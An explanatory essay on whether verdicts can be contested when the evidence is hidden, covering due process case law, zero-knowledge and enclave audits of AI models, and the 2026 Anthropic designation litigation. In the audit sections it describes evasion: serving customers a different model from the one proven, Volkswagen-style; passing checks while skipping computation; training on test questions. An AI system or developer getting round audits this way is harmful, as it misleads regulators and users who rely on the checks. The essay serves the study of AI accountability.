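# Can a verdict be contested when the evidence behind it is hidden by design?

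## What does it mean to contest a verdict?

A verdict is a finding with consequences. A bank that refuses a loan gives a verdict on a person, and an auditor who passes or fails an AI system gives one on the system and its developer. To contest a verdict is to present reasons or evidence against it to someone who must consider them and can change it. A complaints inbox that nobody has to read fails the first condition, and a sympathetic official with no power to reverse the verdict fails the second. Contestability is the degree to which the people affected can contest a verdict in practice. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for US government agencies, defines it as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision".

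A challenger usually begins by asking for the evidence, and sometimes the decider refuses to share it. Hidden evidence is material that a verdict rests on but that the decider withholds from those who may want to contest it. The reasons can be good ones. Intelligence agencies protect informants, hospitals protect patients, and companies protect models that cost them a great deal to train. A newer case, from cryptographers and AI researchers, is the privacy-preserving audit, in which outsiders learn whether a model or a dataset passed a check without seeing the model or the data. Some of these audits use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. These audits are designed to keep the evidence hidden permanently.

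Two British human rights organisations, JUSTICE and Liberty, listed for the Court of Appeal what a party to a civil claim loses when the other side's evidence is closed to him. He does not know the whole case he has to meet. He cannot challenge the closed evidence or attend the part of the trial that deals with it, and he may never receive the court's full reasons, which leaves him little to appeal against. They were campaigning against the procedure and described it at its most severe, but their list fairly describes what is at risk.

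### Audits, explanations and recourse

An auditor examines a system against a standard and reports the result. No one has to object first, and the people the system judges may never hear of the audit. An audit can uncover a fault that no single applicant could see in her own file. But it covers only what the auditor chose to examine, and its result is itself a verdict that someone may want to contest.

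Receiving an explanation is different again. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) point out that an explanation describes how a system reached its decision but leaves open whether the decision complied with the relevant rules. They propose that every contestable system carry a "compliance contract", a formal list of rules against which a reviewer can test a disputed decision. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated fares rose by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. One rule they suggest would keep each price tier within 30% of its average over the previous five years. A passenger could then contest a fare by showing that it broke the rule, but not by arguing that the 30% limit is far too generous. This account of contesting is therefore narrower than the word suggests.

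Computer scientists use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs within her control. A refused borrower might be told to earn €200 more a month, close one credit card and apply again. Such advice can be useful, but Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, report earlier critics' objection that it assumes the refusal was correct. An applicant who contests the refusal asks the bank to change its decision without changing anything about herself. These distinctions are not settled. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but no consensus on what it is.

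### Who objects, and on what grounds

The most familiar objector is the person the decision is about, who knows her own circumstances well but very little about the model. A developer that failed an audit, by contrast, knows its model thoroughly and can pay for lawyers, but it may not have seen the test questions or the grading.

Outsiders who doubt that an AI system should have passed are poorly placed to contest the verdict. The developer has its certificate, and neither it nor the auditor has any reason to complain. Researchers, competitors and members of the public who suspect a mistake have usually received no notice and have no forum in which to raise it. Landau and colleagues want agencies to notify the public before they adopt an automated system, early enough for people to challenge the system as a whole. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further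 and calls for a group right to contest AI systems, held by the affected groups. If adopted, these proposals would give outsiders the standing that a person who has lost a benefit or a job already has.

Suppose a woman asks her bank for €20,000 to open a bakery, and the bank refuses her, relying on its scoring software. She might object on any of five grounds.

1. *The facts are wrong.* Her credit file contains an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another customer with the same name.
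2. *The evidence examined is not the evidence that matters.* Every entry in the file is correct, but the software scored her card payments as a student and ignored the accounts of the market stall that she has since run at a profit.
3. *The rule was misapplied.* The bank's policy disregards missed payments more than two years old. Hers is three years old, and the software counted it.
4. *The rule is inadequate.* The software followed the policy to the letter. The policy takes points off anyone who has moved house twice in three years, and she thinks this says nothing about whether she will repay.
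5. *The decider was biased or lacked authority.* The bank's own terms require a loan officer to review each refusal. No officer did, or the one who did earns a bonus for keeping lending down.

Each ground for objecting requires different evidence, so keeping one piece secret can block one objection completely without affecting another. To correct the phone bill, the borrower has to see the entry. To show that the software misapplied the policy, she needs both the policy and the inputs. To challenge the rule about moving house, she needs evidence of how thousands of other borrowers behaved, and her own file hardly helps.

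The other objectors can appeal on the same grounds. A developer that failed the audit may say that the auditor marked correct answers as wrong, which is a dispute about facts. Outsiders may say that the auditor examined the wrong evidence, because it tested one version of a model while the company sold another.

Landau and colleagues list ways automated decisions go wrong, and most of them fit these headings: false or irrelevant data about the individual, software that misstates the law, and a human who misreads the machine's recommendation. Their list also includes the errors a probabilistic tool makes in a certain percentage of cases even when everything works as intended, which fit less easily. The baker's case may be one of these errors. She may be a good borrower who resembles bad ones, with no false entry or broken rule to point to. She would then have to argue either that the bank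 overlooked evidence that sets her apart, or that a rule with this error rate is inadequate.

### The right to answer

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer who had risen from draftsman to general manager of a firm that built equipment for the US Navy. In 1951 a military board revoked his security clearance, alleging that he had associated with Communists and visited the Russian embassy. He replied at a hearing that the suspect acquaintances were friends of his former wife, and that he had gone to embassies to sell the firm's products. Senior colleagues supported him, and the government called no witnesses. The appeal board relied on confidential reports that Greene never saw, and it had apparently not questioned the informants or the investigators who interviewed them, but it cleared him. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy barred him again, without a hearing, and he lost his job and,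 in effect, his profession. At a later hearing board members read him remarks from unnamed "friends", one of whom thought he had fallen for his wife's "wild theories".

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), Chief Justice Warren wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that when government action seriously injures a person and its reasonableness depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. Later courts have quoted this principle. Warren added that witnesses forget and that some lie out of malice or prejudice.

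Greene won only because neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Defense Department to take away a man's livelihood by such a procedure. The Court expressly left open whether the Constitution would permit one. Justice Harlan agreed with the result but complained that the majority had discussed the constitutional question it said it was not deciding. Justice Clark, in dissent, thought the case was simple because nobody has a constitutional right to government secrets, even if his job depends on them.

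Eleven years later the principle did become part of a constitutional holding, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a caseworker's recommendation, a letter and a review on paper by a higher official. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person, and got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, but he said he did not use drugs. Altagracia Guzman faced losing hers for not helping the city to sue her estranged husband, but she said the policy did not apply to her case. The Court named these two kinds of dispute, over facts and over the application of rules, as the ones for which a hearing matters. It did not present the hearing as a place to challenge the welfare rules themselves.

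The Court required four things before the city could cut off aid:

- notice, in good time, with detailed reasons for the proposed decision;
- disclosure of the case against the recipient, with a chance to question adverse witnesses and to present evidence in person;
- a decision that rests only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, with a statement of the reasons and of the evidence relied on;
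- an impartial decider who took no part in the decision under review.

Recipients could also bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to provide one. The Court considered written statements inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively and because a letter cannot be adjusted as the official's concerns become clear.

### What a hearing costs

New York argued that most people accept the end of their benefits without protest, so hearings beforehand would cost more than they saved. It did not deny that hearings help. The majority thought the stakes were too high to end benefits without a hearing first. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would now have to keep paying people who were never entitled to benefits, with little hope of recovering the money. He also objected that the majority's balancing gave no indication of how the next case would be decided.

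In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), a state agency told George Eldridge that he was no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not the strained back the agency had recorded, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped, and he sued, claiming a right to a hearing before the cut-off. The Supreme Court weighed three factors and ruled against him, six to two.

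The first is the private interest at stake. Eldridge would receive full back pay if he eventually won, so he stood to lose income only in the meantime. That could be serious, since more than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. But disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and the Court judged the likely hardship smaller than in *Goldberg*.

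The next factor is the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of further safeguards. Disability decisions depend mostly on doctors' reports and seldom on whether a witness is honest. The worker could also read his whole file, received a summary of the evidence and the tentative reasons, and could answer in writing. An oral hearing would therefore add little.

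The last factor is the government's interest, including the expense of holding more hearings and paying benefits while people wait for them. The Court observed that this money might in the end come "out of the pockets of the deserving", because welfare budgets are limited.

The objection from cost can be written as a formula, although the Court offered none and said that financial cost alone does not settle the matter. Let *p* be the chance that the first decision is wrong, *s* the share of wrong decisions that a hearing would correct, *L* the harm that each correction prevents, and *c* the cost of a hearing. A hearing is worth its cost when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*. Much depends on *p*, which the parties in *Mathews* disputed. The reversal rate was 3.3% overall but 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court gave neither figure much weight because claimants could add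 new evidence on appeal.

A reversal rate counts only the errors that somebody appealed and a reviewer recognised. If people cannot see the evidence against them, fewer will appeal and fewer appeals will succeed, so a secret procedure can appear to have a low error rate because it is secret. *Mathews* is also weak support for withholding evidence to save money, since the Court accepted a cheaper procedure partly because Eldridge had full access to his file.

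### Fewer errors, or respect for the person

One justification for a hearing is that it can catch mistakes. The other is that people are entitled to take part in decisions about themselves, whether or not their participation changes the result. The High Court's *R (on the application of Brockie) v Parole Board* (2025) is a good test of the second, because the judge saw no realistic chance that a hearing would free the prisoner. Daniel Brockie had absconded nine days after his release from an English prison and stayed at large for 26 months. After his return, the Parole Board declined to release him and then refused him an oral hearing. His lawyers wanted one so that he could take part in planning his eventual release.

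The judge quoted the UK Supreme Court's leading case on parole hearings, in which Lord Reed held that a hearing also reflects a prisoner's legitimate interest in participating, where he has "something useful to contribute". Brockie's lawyers had already made every possible argument in writing, so the judge thought fairness did not require a hearing here as long as the Board considered those arguments and answered them. He quashed the refusal because the Board had not done so. The second decision-maker had only reviewed a colleague's decision, and had brushed aside the point that Brockie had been unable to put his case the first time. Brockie won a right to have someone engage with his argument, which is far less demanding than a hearing.

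Oral hearings can be scarce. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the Parole Board made 734 final decisions on whether to end the licences of people released from indeterminate sentences, and it directed four oral hearings, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Hanson v Parole Board*, an article on a 2026 judgment against the Board's guidance to its members.

The two justifications for hearings lead to different conclusions when the evidence is hidden. If hearings exist to catch errors, a method that catches more errors for less money may replace them. One candidate is a cryptographic proof that the bank applied its policy correctly to the baker's file. But if hearings exist because she is entitled to take part in the decision, the proof does not let her do so. Lord Reed's condition makes her position even harder, because without seeing the evidence she cannot tell whether she has anything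 useful to contribute.

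## What does a privacy-preserving audit prove?

The bank that refused the baker does not want to publish its scoring software or its other customers' files, and a regulator does not want to take the bank's word that it lends fairly. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) describe the dilemma that the party with the secret must either disclose far more than the question requires or prove nothing. In 1985 one of them, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, helped invent a way to prove a single statement about secret data without revealing the rest. To use it, the bank needs a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

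### Commitments

A commitment is a published code that fixes a piece of secret data, so that its owner cannot later swap it for another. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to a locked box. A bank writes its data on a sheet of paper, locks the sheet in the box, gives the box to a regulator and keeps the key. The regulator cannot read the sheet until the bank hands over the key, and the bank cannot alter the sheet after giving up the box. Cryptographers call the first property hiding and the second binding.

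In software, the bank can make a commitment with a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, so the string binds the bank to one file. To keep the file's contents hidden, the bank adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. If it hashed only the word "approved" or "refused", an outsider could hash both words and see which string matched. To open the commitment later, the bank reveals the file and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

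A commitment by itself establishes nothing about the contents. The bank could lock up a blank sheet.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers call the party that holds the secret the prover, and the party that checks the proof the verifier. A proof procedure is complete if an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. It is sound if a prover with a false statement almost always fails, however cleverly he cheats, and the verifier can make his chance of success as small as she likes. It is zero-knowledge if she learns nothing about the secret except that the statement is true, even if she cheats. Formally, this means she could have generated everything she saw by herself, knowing only that the statement was true.

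Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised a proof in the 1980s that shows how one procedure can do all this. It concerns a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. The prover claims to know a way to colour every point red, blue or purple so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. For large graphs nobody knows a fast general method of finding such a colouring, so it can be a real secret. Prover and verifier then repeat the following round many times:

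1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that all the red points may become purple, for example. He then commits to the colour of each point separately.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that edge.
4. If the colours are the same, the verifier rejects the proof. If they differ, the two start a new round with a new swap and new commitments.

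Suppose the graph has 100 edges and the prover has no valid colouring. Whatever colours he commits to, at least one edge joins two points of the same colour, so the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching him in each round. His chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Another 1,000 rounds reduce it to at most about two in a billion. The argument depends on the commitments being binding. Otherwise he could wait for the verifier to choose an edge and then name two different colours.

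In each round, the verifier sees two different colours that the prover has chosen at random. Because he swaps the colours again each round, she cannot infer anything from a red point in one round about a red point in the next, so she cannot piece the colouring together. She could have produced the same kind of list of colour pairs herself by rolling dice.

A standard translation turns any check, meaning a computer program that hidden data must pass, into a graph. It also turns the bank's data into a colouring of that graph, which is valid exactly when the data pass. Bamberger and colleagues warn that this general method often needs too much computation. Practical systems instead rewrite the check as a long series of additions and multiplications. The prover commits to all the intermediate results, and the verifier tests them at a few random places.

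The colouring proof convinces only the verifier who picked the edges. A recording of it would persuade nobody else, because the prover and a friendly verifier could have agreed on the edges beforehand. Many newer proofs consist of a single message that anyone can check at any time. Their random challenges come from a string that everyone trusts to be random, or from a hash of the prover's own messages. This makes an audit easier to contest, because a person affected by it can check the proof herself without asking the auditor.

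### A lender's proof, step by step

Bamberger and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Suppose the baker's bank wants to show that its approval rates for women and men last year differed by at most 5 percentage points.

To fix the data, the bank makes a table of last year's applications, listing each applicant's sex and the decision, and publishes a commitment to the table. Mathematics guarantees that the commitment fits only one table, but not that the table is the true record of last year's lending. For that, the verifier needs outside assurance, such as an independent witness or a penalty for perjury.

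*Agree the check.* Let *n*₁ be the number of women who applied and *a*₁ the number approved, with *n*₂ and *a*₂ for the men. The bank passes if *a*₁/*n*₁ and *a*₂/*n*₂ differ by no more than 0.05. Proof systems handle whole numbers best, so a programmer would multiply out the fractions:

20 × |*a*₁*n*₂ − *a*₂*n*₁| ≤ *n*₁*n*₂

If the bank approved 2,480 of 4,000 women (62%) and 3,960 of 6,000 men (66%), the left side is 19.2 million and the right side is 24 million, so the bank passes. The people who write the check decide whether 5 percentage points is a sensible limit. They can only write checks for requirements precise enough to program. In *ZKAP*, a proposal for such audits under the EU's AI Act, the lawyer Radoslavov leaves concepts such as reasonableness and proportionality to human judgement. He also acknowledges that no working prototype of his protocol exists.

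The bank's software produces the proof from the table, the commitment and the check. The verifier's software takes the proof, the commitment and the check, and accepts or rejects the proof.

At the end an outsider has seen:

- the commitment and the date on which the bank published it;
- the text of the check, including the period, the definitions of the two groups and the 5-point limit;
- the public settings that the proof software needs, such as the key for verifying the proof;
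- the proof itself, a file that she cannot read in any useful sense;
- her own software's answer.

She may also learn an upper limit on the number of applications, because the prover usually has to fix the size of the calculation in advance. She does not learn that the gap was 4 points, and a gap of 0.1 points would have looked the same to her. She also does not learn which group fared worse, exactly how many people applied or how the bank scores them. The bank could prove more, such as the two exact rates, or that an explanation it gave to an applicant really came from its model, but it would have to agree to do so first.

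### Shared secrets and sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof needs one party that holds all the secret data. Suppose the audit concerns ethnicity instead of sex, and the national statistics office records ethnicity but the bank does not. Neither may give its list to the other. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate an agreed result from their combined data without revealing that data to each other. Their computers exchange messages that are meaningless on their own, and in the usual design each message comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the sender followed the rules. The bank and the statistics office would learn only the gap in approval rates, or only whether it exceeded 5 points.

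A secure enclave relies on hardware instead. It is a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code on secret data and signs a statement of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a common problem in AI testing, where the developer will not give the auditor its model and the auditor will not give the developer the test questions, in case the developer trains the model on them. In this design, the enclave starts from published software and signs a statement identifying it. Both parties check the signature, then encrypt their secrets and send them in. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score, with a signed statement that links it to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. This statement goes into a public log.

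The design is unusual in this field because a person who later uses the model inside an enclave receives a signed record linking her prompt and the answer to the audited model and its score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that she could take the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Each method moves trust from the audited company to something else. This is true even of zero-knowledge proofs, as *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points out. The verifier still relies on the cryptography, the software that implements it and the link between the commitment and the thing under audit. Some proof systems also need a one-off setup, and a dishonest organiser could forge proofs afterwards. Multi-party computation, at least in the faster versions the paper compares, fails if the parties secretly pool what they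 know. It also requires them all to be online at the same time and to exchange megabytes or gigabytes of data.

With an enclave, everyone has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or interfere with them. An auditor can run the same test on hardware from several makers. Outsiders can then believe the result if they trust any one of the makers, but a flaw in any one of the products could leak the model. Enclaves are fast, however. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite older systems in which an enclave took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation on image models. Zero-knowledge proofs commonly take thousands of times as long.

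### Procedural regularity

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues propose using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check how an authority decides all its cases. An authority has procedural regularity if it decides every case under the same rule, fixed in advance. They claim that an authority can demonstrate this to the public without full transparency.

They also argue that transparency would not be enough. Most people cannot read source code, and experts often struggle to predict what a program will do. If the authority uses machine learning, the code may show only how the model was trained, not the rule it learned. Even someone who understands a published rule cannot tell whether the authority used it in her case. In a shorter essay with the same title, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) give the example of a lottery whose code is perfectly fair. An official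 could rerun the lottery until it picked their preferred winners, and the code would not show this.

The other part is a method in which the authority publishes a commitment to its rule before the first case. With each decision, it publishes a proof that the committed rule, applied to that person's data, gives that outcome. For a lottery, it also fixes the source of its random numbers beforehand so that nobody can draw again. Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the US State Department's diversity visa lottery and argue that similar techniques can establish some other properties, such as that a lender ignored an applicant's race.

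The argument against relying on transparency is persuasive, and the method can also catch favouritism that individual complaints miss. Someone who benefits when an official bends the rule will not complain, but a system that requires a proof for every case would expose the exception. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy.

The word "rule" is also ambiguous, because the proof concerns a program, while people usually argue about a written policy. In the baker's case, the bank's written policy disregards her old missed payment, but the software counted it. If the bank had committed to that faulty software, it could correctly prove that it treated her as it treated everyone else, and she would still be right to object. To make that objection, she would need to compare the policy with the code, or at least know which payments the code counted.

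### What researchers have built

Most existing systems prove statements about inference, the step in which a trained model turns an input into an output. They typically prove that a given output came from the committed model. ZkAudit (2024) also covered training. As Scaramuzza and colleagues describe it, a developer could use it to prove facts about the training data and the training of an image classifier or a recommendation system, while keeping the data and the model secret. The possible audits included searches for censorship and for copyrighted material.

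Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, which makes such proofs a repeatable routine for engineers and auditors. In their main example, a financial institution shows an auditor that its approved model produced a credit score from approved input data. The auditor receives the proof, a key for checking it, and commitments to the model and to the set of approved inputs. On a desktop-class Apple computer, the smallest model in their tests calculated a result in 4.7 microseconds and took about 0.6 seconds to prove it, more than 100,000 times as long. That delay would hardly matter for a single disputed loan. The proofs for image models took almost eight seconds whether the model had 0.4 million or 3.5 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The software had padded all the calculations to the same length, so these results are weak evidence of how proving time grows with model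 size.

A customer who pays a cloud company to train a model further, without ever seeing the model, has a different worry, that the company may skip some of the work or tamper with it. AFTune, the system presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the company commit to intermediate states during training. Afterwards the customer chooses some blocks of the work, and an enclave recomputes them. If the company has tampered with 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the customer checks 10 at random, she has about a 65% chance of catching it. Small changes are harder to find. With one of the settings, when the company altered 10% of the parameters at a single step, the customer had to check half of the blocks to have an even chance of detecting it. The customer decides what to examine after the company has committed itself, which gives her more control than most privacy-preserving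 audits give an outsider, although AFTune offers no zero-knowledge proof.

Proofs for large language models have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters, in a single run, by proving only a random sample of its layers. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

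*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produced proofs for complete replies from a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. These proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each reveals a little of the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's parameters, so for now the system suits models that are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the parameters. Its developers used it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. As of late 2026, this is the largest clear case of a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's output.

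| System | Source | What it establishes | Largest model | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps | Scaramuzza and colleagues | An output came from the committed model and an approved input | 3.5 million parameters | 7.8 seconds per proof |
| Attestable Audits | Schnabl and colleagues | A test score belongs to this model and this test (enclave) | 8 billion, in compressed form | 1.84 tokens per second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
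| AFTune | Jin and colleagues | The sampled blocks of training were correct (enclave) | 14 billion | Training 11–28% slower; 30–122 seconds to check a block |
| Sable | Solberg | A whole reply came from the committed model (not zero-knowledge) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Solberg | By default, one token was the committed model's first choice | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 |

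The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the last column gives only a rough idea of progress. The price of Attestable Audits is high mainly because the prototype ran on ordinary processors. The same compressed model cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens without an enclave, while an uncompressed version on a graphics processor cost $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable graphics processor to reduce the overhead to about five times. Zero-knowledge proofs still take far longer than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per graphics processor at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-processor server needs to process the same input.

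A safety score requires many such proofs. If an auditor asks 500 questions, and each question with its answer fills 4,096 tokens, the proofs would take about 13 hours on one processor and cost about $32 at Sable's speed and price. A company that spends millions on training could easily afford that, so for models of this size, cost is becoming a weak excuse for not offering proof. But the developer would still need a separate proof that it graded the answers correctly.

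These proofs also establish less than the name of the model suggests. Ordinary language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly from one machine to another. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version ranks the same next token highest as the original does at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's differs from the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. Unless the company serves customers the whole-number version, its proof applies only to a model similar to the one they use. Scaramuzza and colleagues add that a company could keep producing proofs about the approved model while running another one for its customers. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that behaved differently during emissions tests.

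### When no proof arrives

All these methods need the cooperation of whoever holds the secret. Completeness means that an honest bank can prove a true statement, but it doesn't ensure that the bank will try. Suppose the true gap in the bank's approval rates is 6 points. The bank cannot produce a proof the verifier's software will accept, so it publishes nothing, and an outsider has only the commitment and the text of the check. She would have the same information if the gap were 1 point and the bank had run out of computer memory, lost the random number behind its commitment or decided the audit was not worth the money, so she can't tell from the missing proof which of these happened.

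A rejected proof is hardly more informative. ZKMLOps returns "non compliant" whenever the proof fails to show that the declared model produced the output. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, any change to the committed files, even recompiling the software, breaks the link to earlier proofs. A harmless update and an unapproved model could therefore lead to the same verdict, and an auditor who sees only the failed proof cannot tell which one caused it.

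With language models, an honest company may be unable to prove that a genuine answer is genuine. Song notes that the model a company actually runs can drift away from its whole-number version in long texts, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, which can leave the company without a proof. Whether this happens depends on the hidden calculation, so the pattern of missing proofs gives away information. Song shows that someone who sends enough queries could exploit it.

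Song's remedy is to make failures rare, at most about one in a million replies, and independent of anything secret. FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the real calculation and tolerates small rounding differences. At its default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Song's goal of making failures uninformative conflicts with the needs of a challenger, who wants to learn something from a missing proof.

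A regulator could treat a missing proof as a fail, which would give the bank a reason to cooperate. But a bank whose software had broken down would also fail, and it might have to open its files to show why. The regulator could instead require the bank to prove the size of the gap, whatever it was, so a bank with a gap of 6 points would have to prove its own failure. This works only if the regulator can compel the bank to answer. Enclaves also depend on cooperation, because a developer can refuse to load its model. Nobody without the bank's table and the random number can supply the missing proof. A journalist may have good evidence from customers that the gap is 6 points, but she cannot prove anything about the data in the commitment.

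## Who is judged on withheld evidence in AI oversight today?

Governments and AI companies already judge people and systems on evidence that they withhold, and they keep it secret by ordinary means. Officials classify documents, companies claim trade secrets, lawyers claim privilege, and sometimes the decision-maker does not send the file. As far as the public record shows, no regulator has yet accepted a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's signed statement in place of seeing a model or its data.

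Secrecy is harder to reverse in a privacy-preserving audit than when an official withholds a file. The official can read the file, and a judge can often order her to produce it. But the regulator in a privacy-preserving audit may never have held the data, so a judge would have to get it from the company whose secrets the audit was meant to protect.

### Developers judged by governments

The best-documented case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using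 Anthropic's products. About an hour later the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. Hegseth wrote in his letter that using Claude in sensitive military systems presented a risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The designation took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to appeal. The reasons were in a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael. Anthropic saw it only after suing, so with the letter alone it could have disputed the conclusion but not the evidence.

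Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Once Anthropic could read this, two of its senior employees answered in written declarations. They said that a deployed model does not change, and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on the claim. The judge concluded that the risk assessment was based on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could easily have cleared up beforehand.

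Other accusations were too vague to answer. Michael complained that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role" in operations and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in one of them, but he gave details only in declarations for the lawsuit. The approval role turned out to be a suggestion that the Pentagon could phone the company to ask for an exception to its usage limits. The questioning was a remark an unnamed executive made to a software vendor, and Anthropic's chief executive had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

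Seeing the memorandum also helped Anthropic argue that the decision was biased. With the technical claims gone, the government's remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. On 27 August 2026 the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, broken the procurement statute and denied the company due process. The judge applied the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to the due process claim. Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for government work were at stake, the risk of error was serious, and the government had shown no urgency that excused it from giving notice first. The government also had no secrets to protect, since it later filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

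The statute behind this designation, section 3252 of the military procurement code, lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that due process required no more than the statute did, but the judge held that complying with a statute does not by itself satisfy the Constitution. The section also restricts court review, but Lawfare pointed out that the restriction does not mention constitutional claims, which left Anthropic a way to bring its case.

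The judge relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese technology company, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Garcia (2026), writing for the appeals court, held that the Secretary should first have told Hesai which unclassified materials he meant to rely on and given it a meaningful opportunity to respond. This right is useful, but it covers only unclassified material, so an agency with a classified file could comply by disclosing only the unclassified part of its evidence.

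### The same company in another court

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The Act normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before the government excludes it, but an agency head may act first if an urgent national security interest requires it. Hegseth used this exception. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the determination was dated 3 March, but the company did not receive it until 19 March, ten days after going to court.

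In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions", including what kind of urgency justifies "truncated statutory procedures". But they thought the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of a court managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

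Anthropic could also ask the Pentagon to reconsider. It did, and the Pentagon refused in June. MLex, a legal news service, reported that the company complained the government should have told it sooner that the designation had been reaffirmed. After losing in California, the government still used this procedure to distinguish the two cases. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit the two designations differed in their legal authority, scope and procedure, "including the post-designation process".

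On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Katsas concluded that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit set by the Act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. Judge Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. For now, an American developer cannot count on seeing the evidence before a designation if the Pentagon says the matter is urgent.

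Disclosure would not have settled the whole dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Henderson replied in effect that the government had produced no evidence of malice. Anthropic could show that it had no access to deployed models, but not that a model contained no hidden flaw. A zero-knowledge proof could have established that the Pentagon was running the model it had tested, but this would not have helped much because Rao doubted what such tests can reveal.

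### An export order and an unpublished framework

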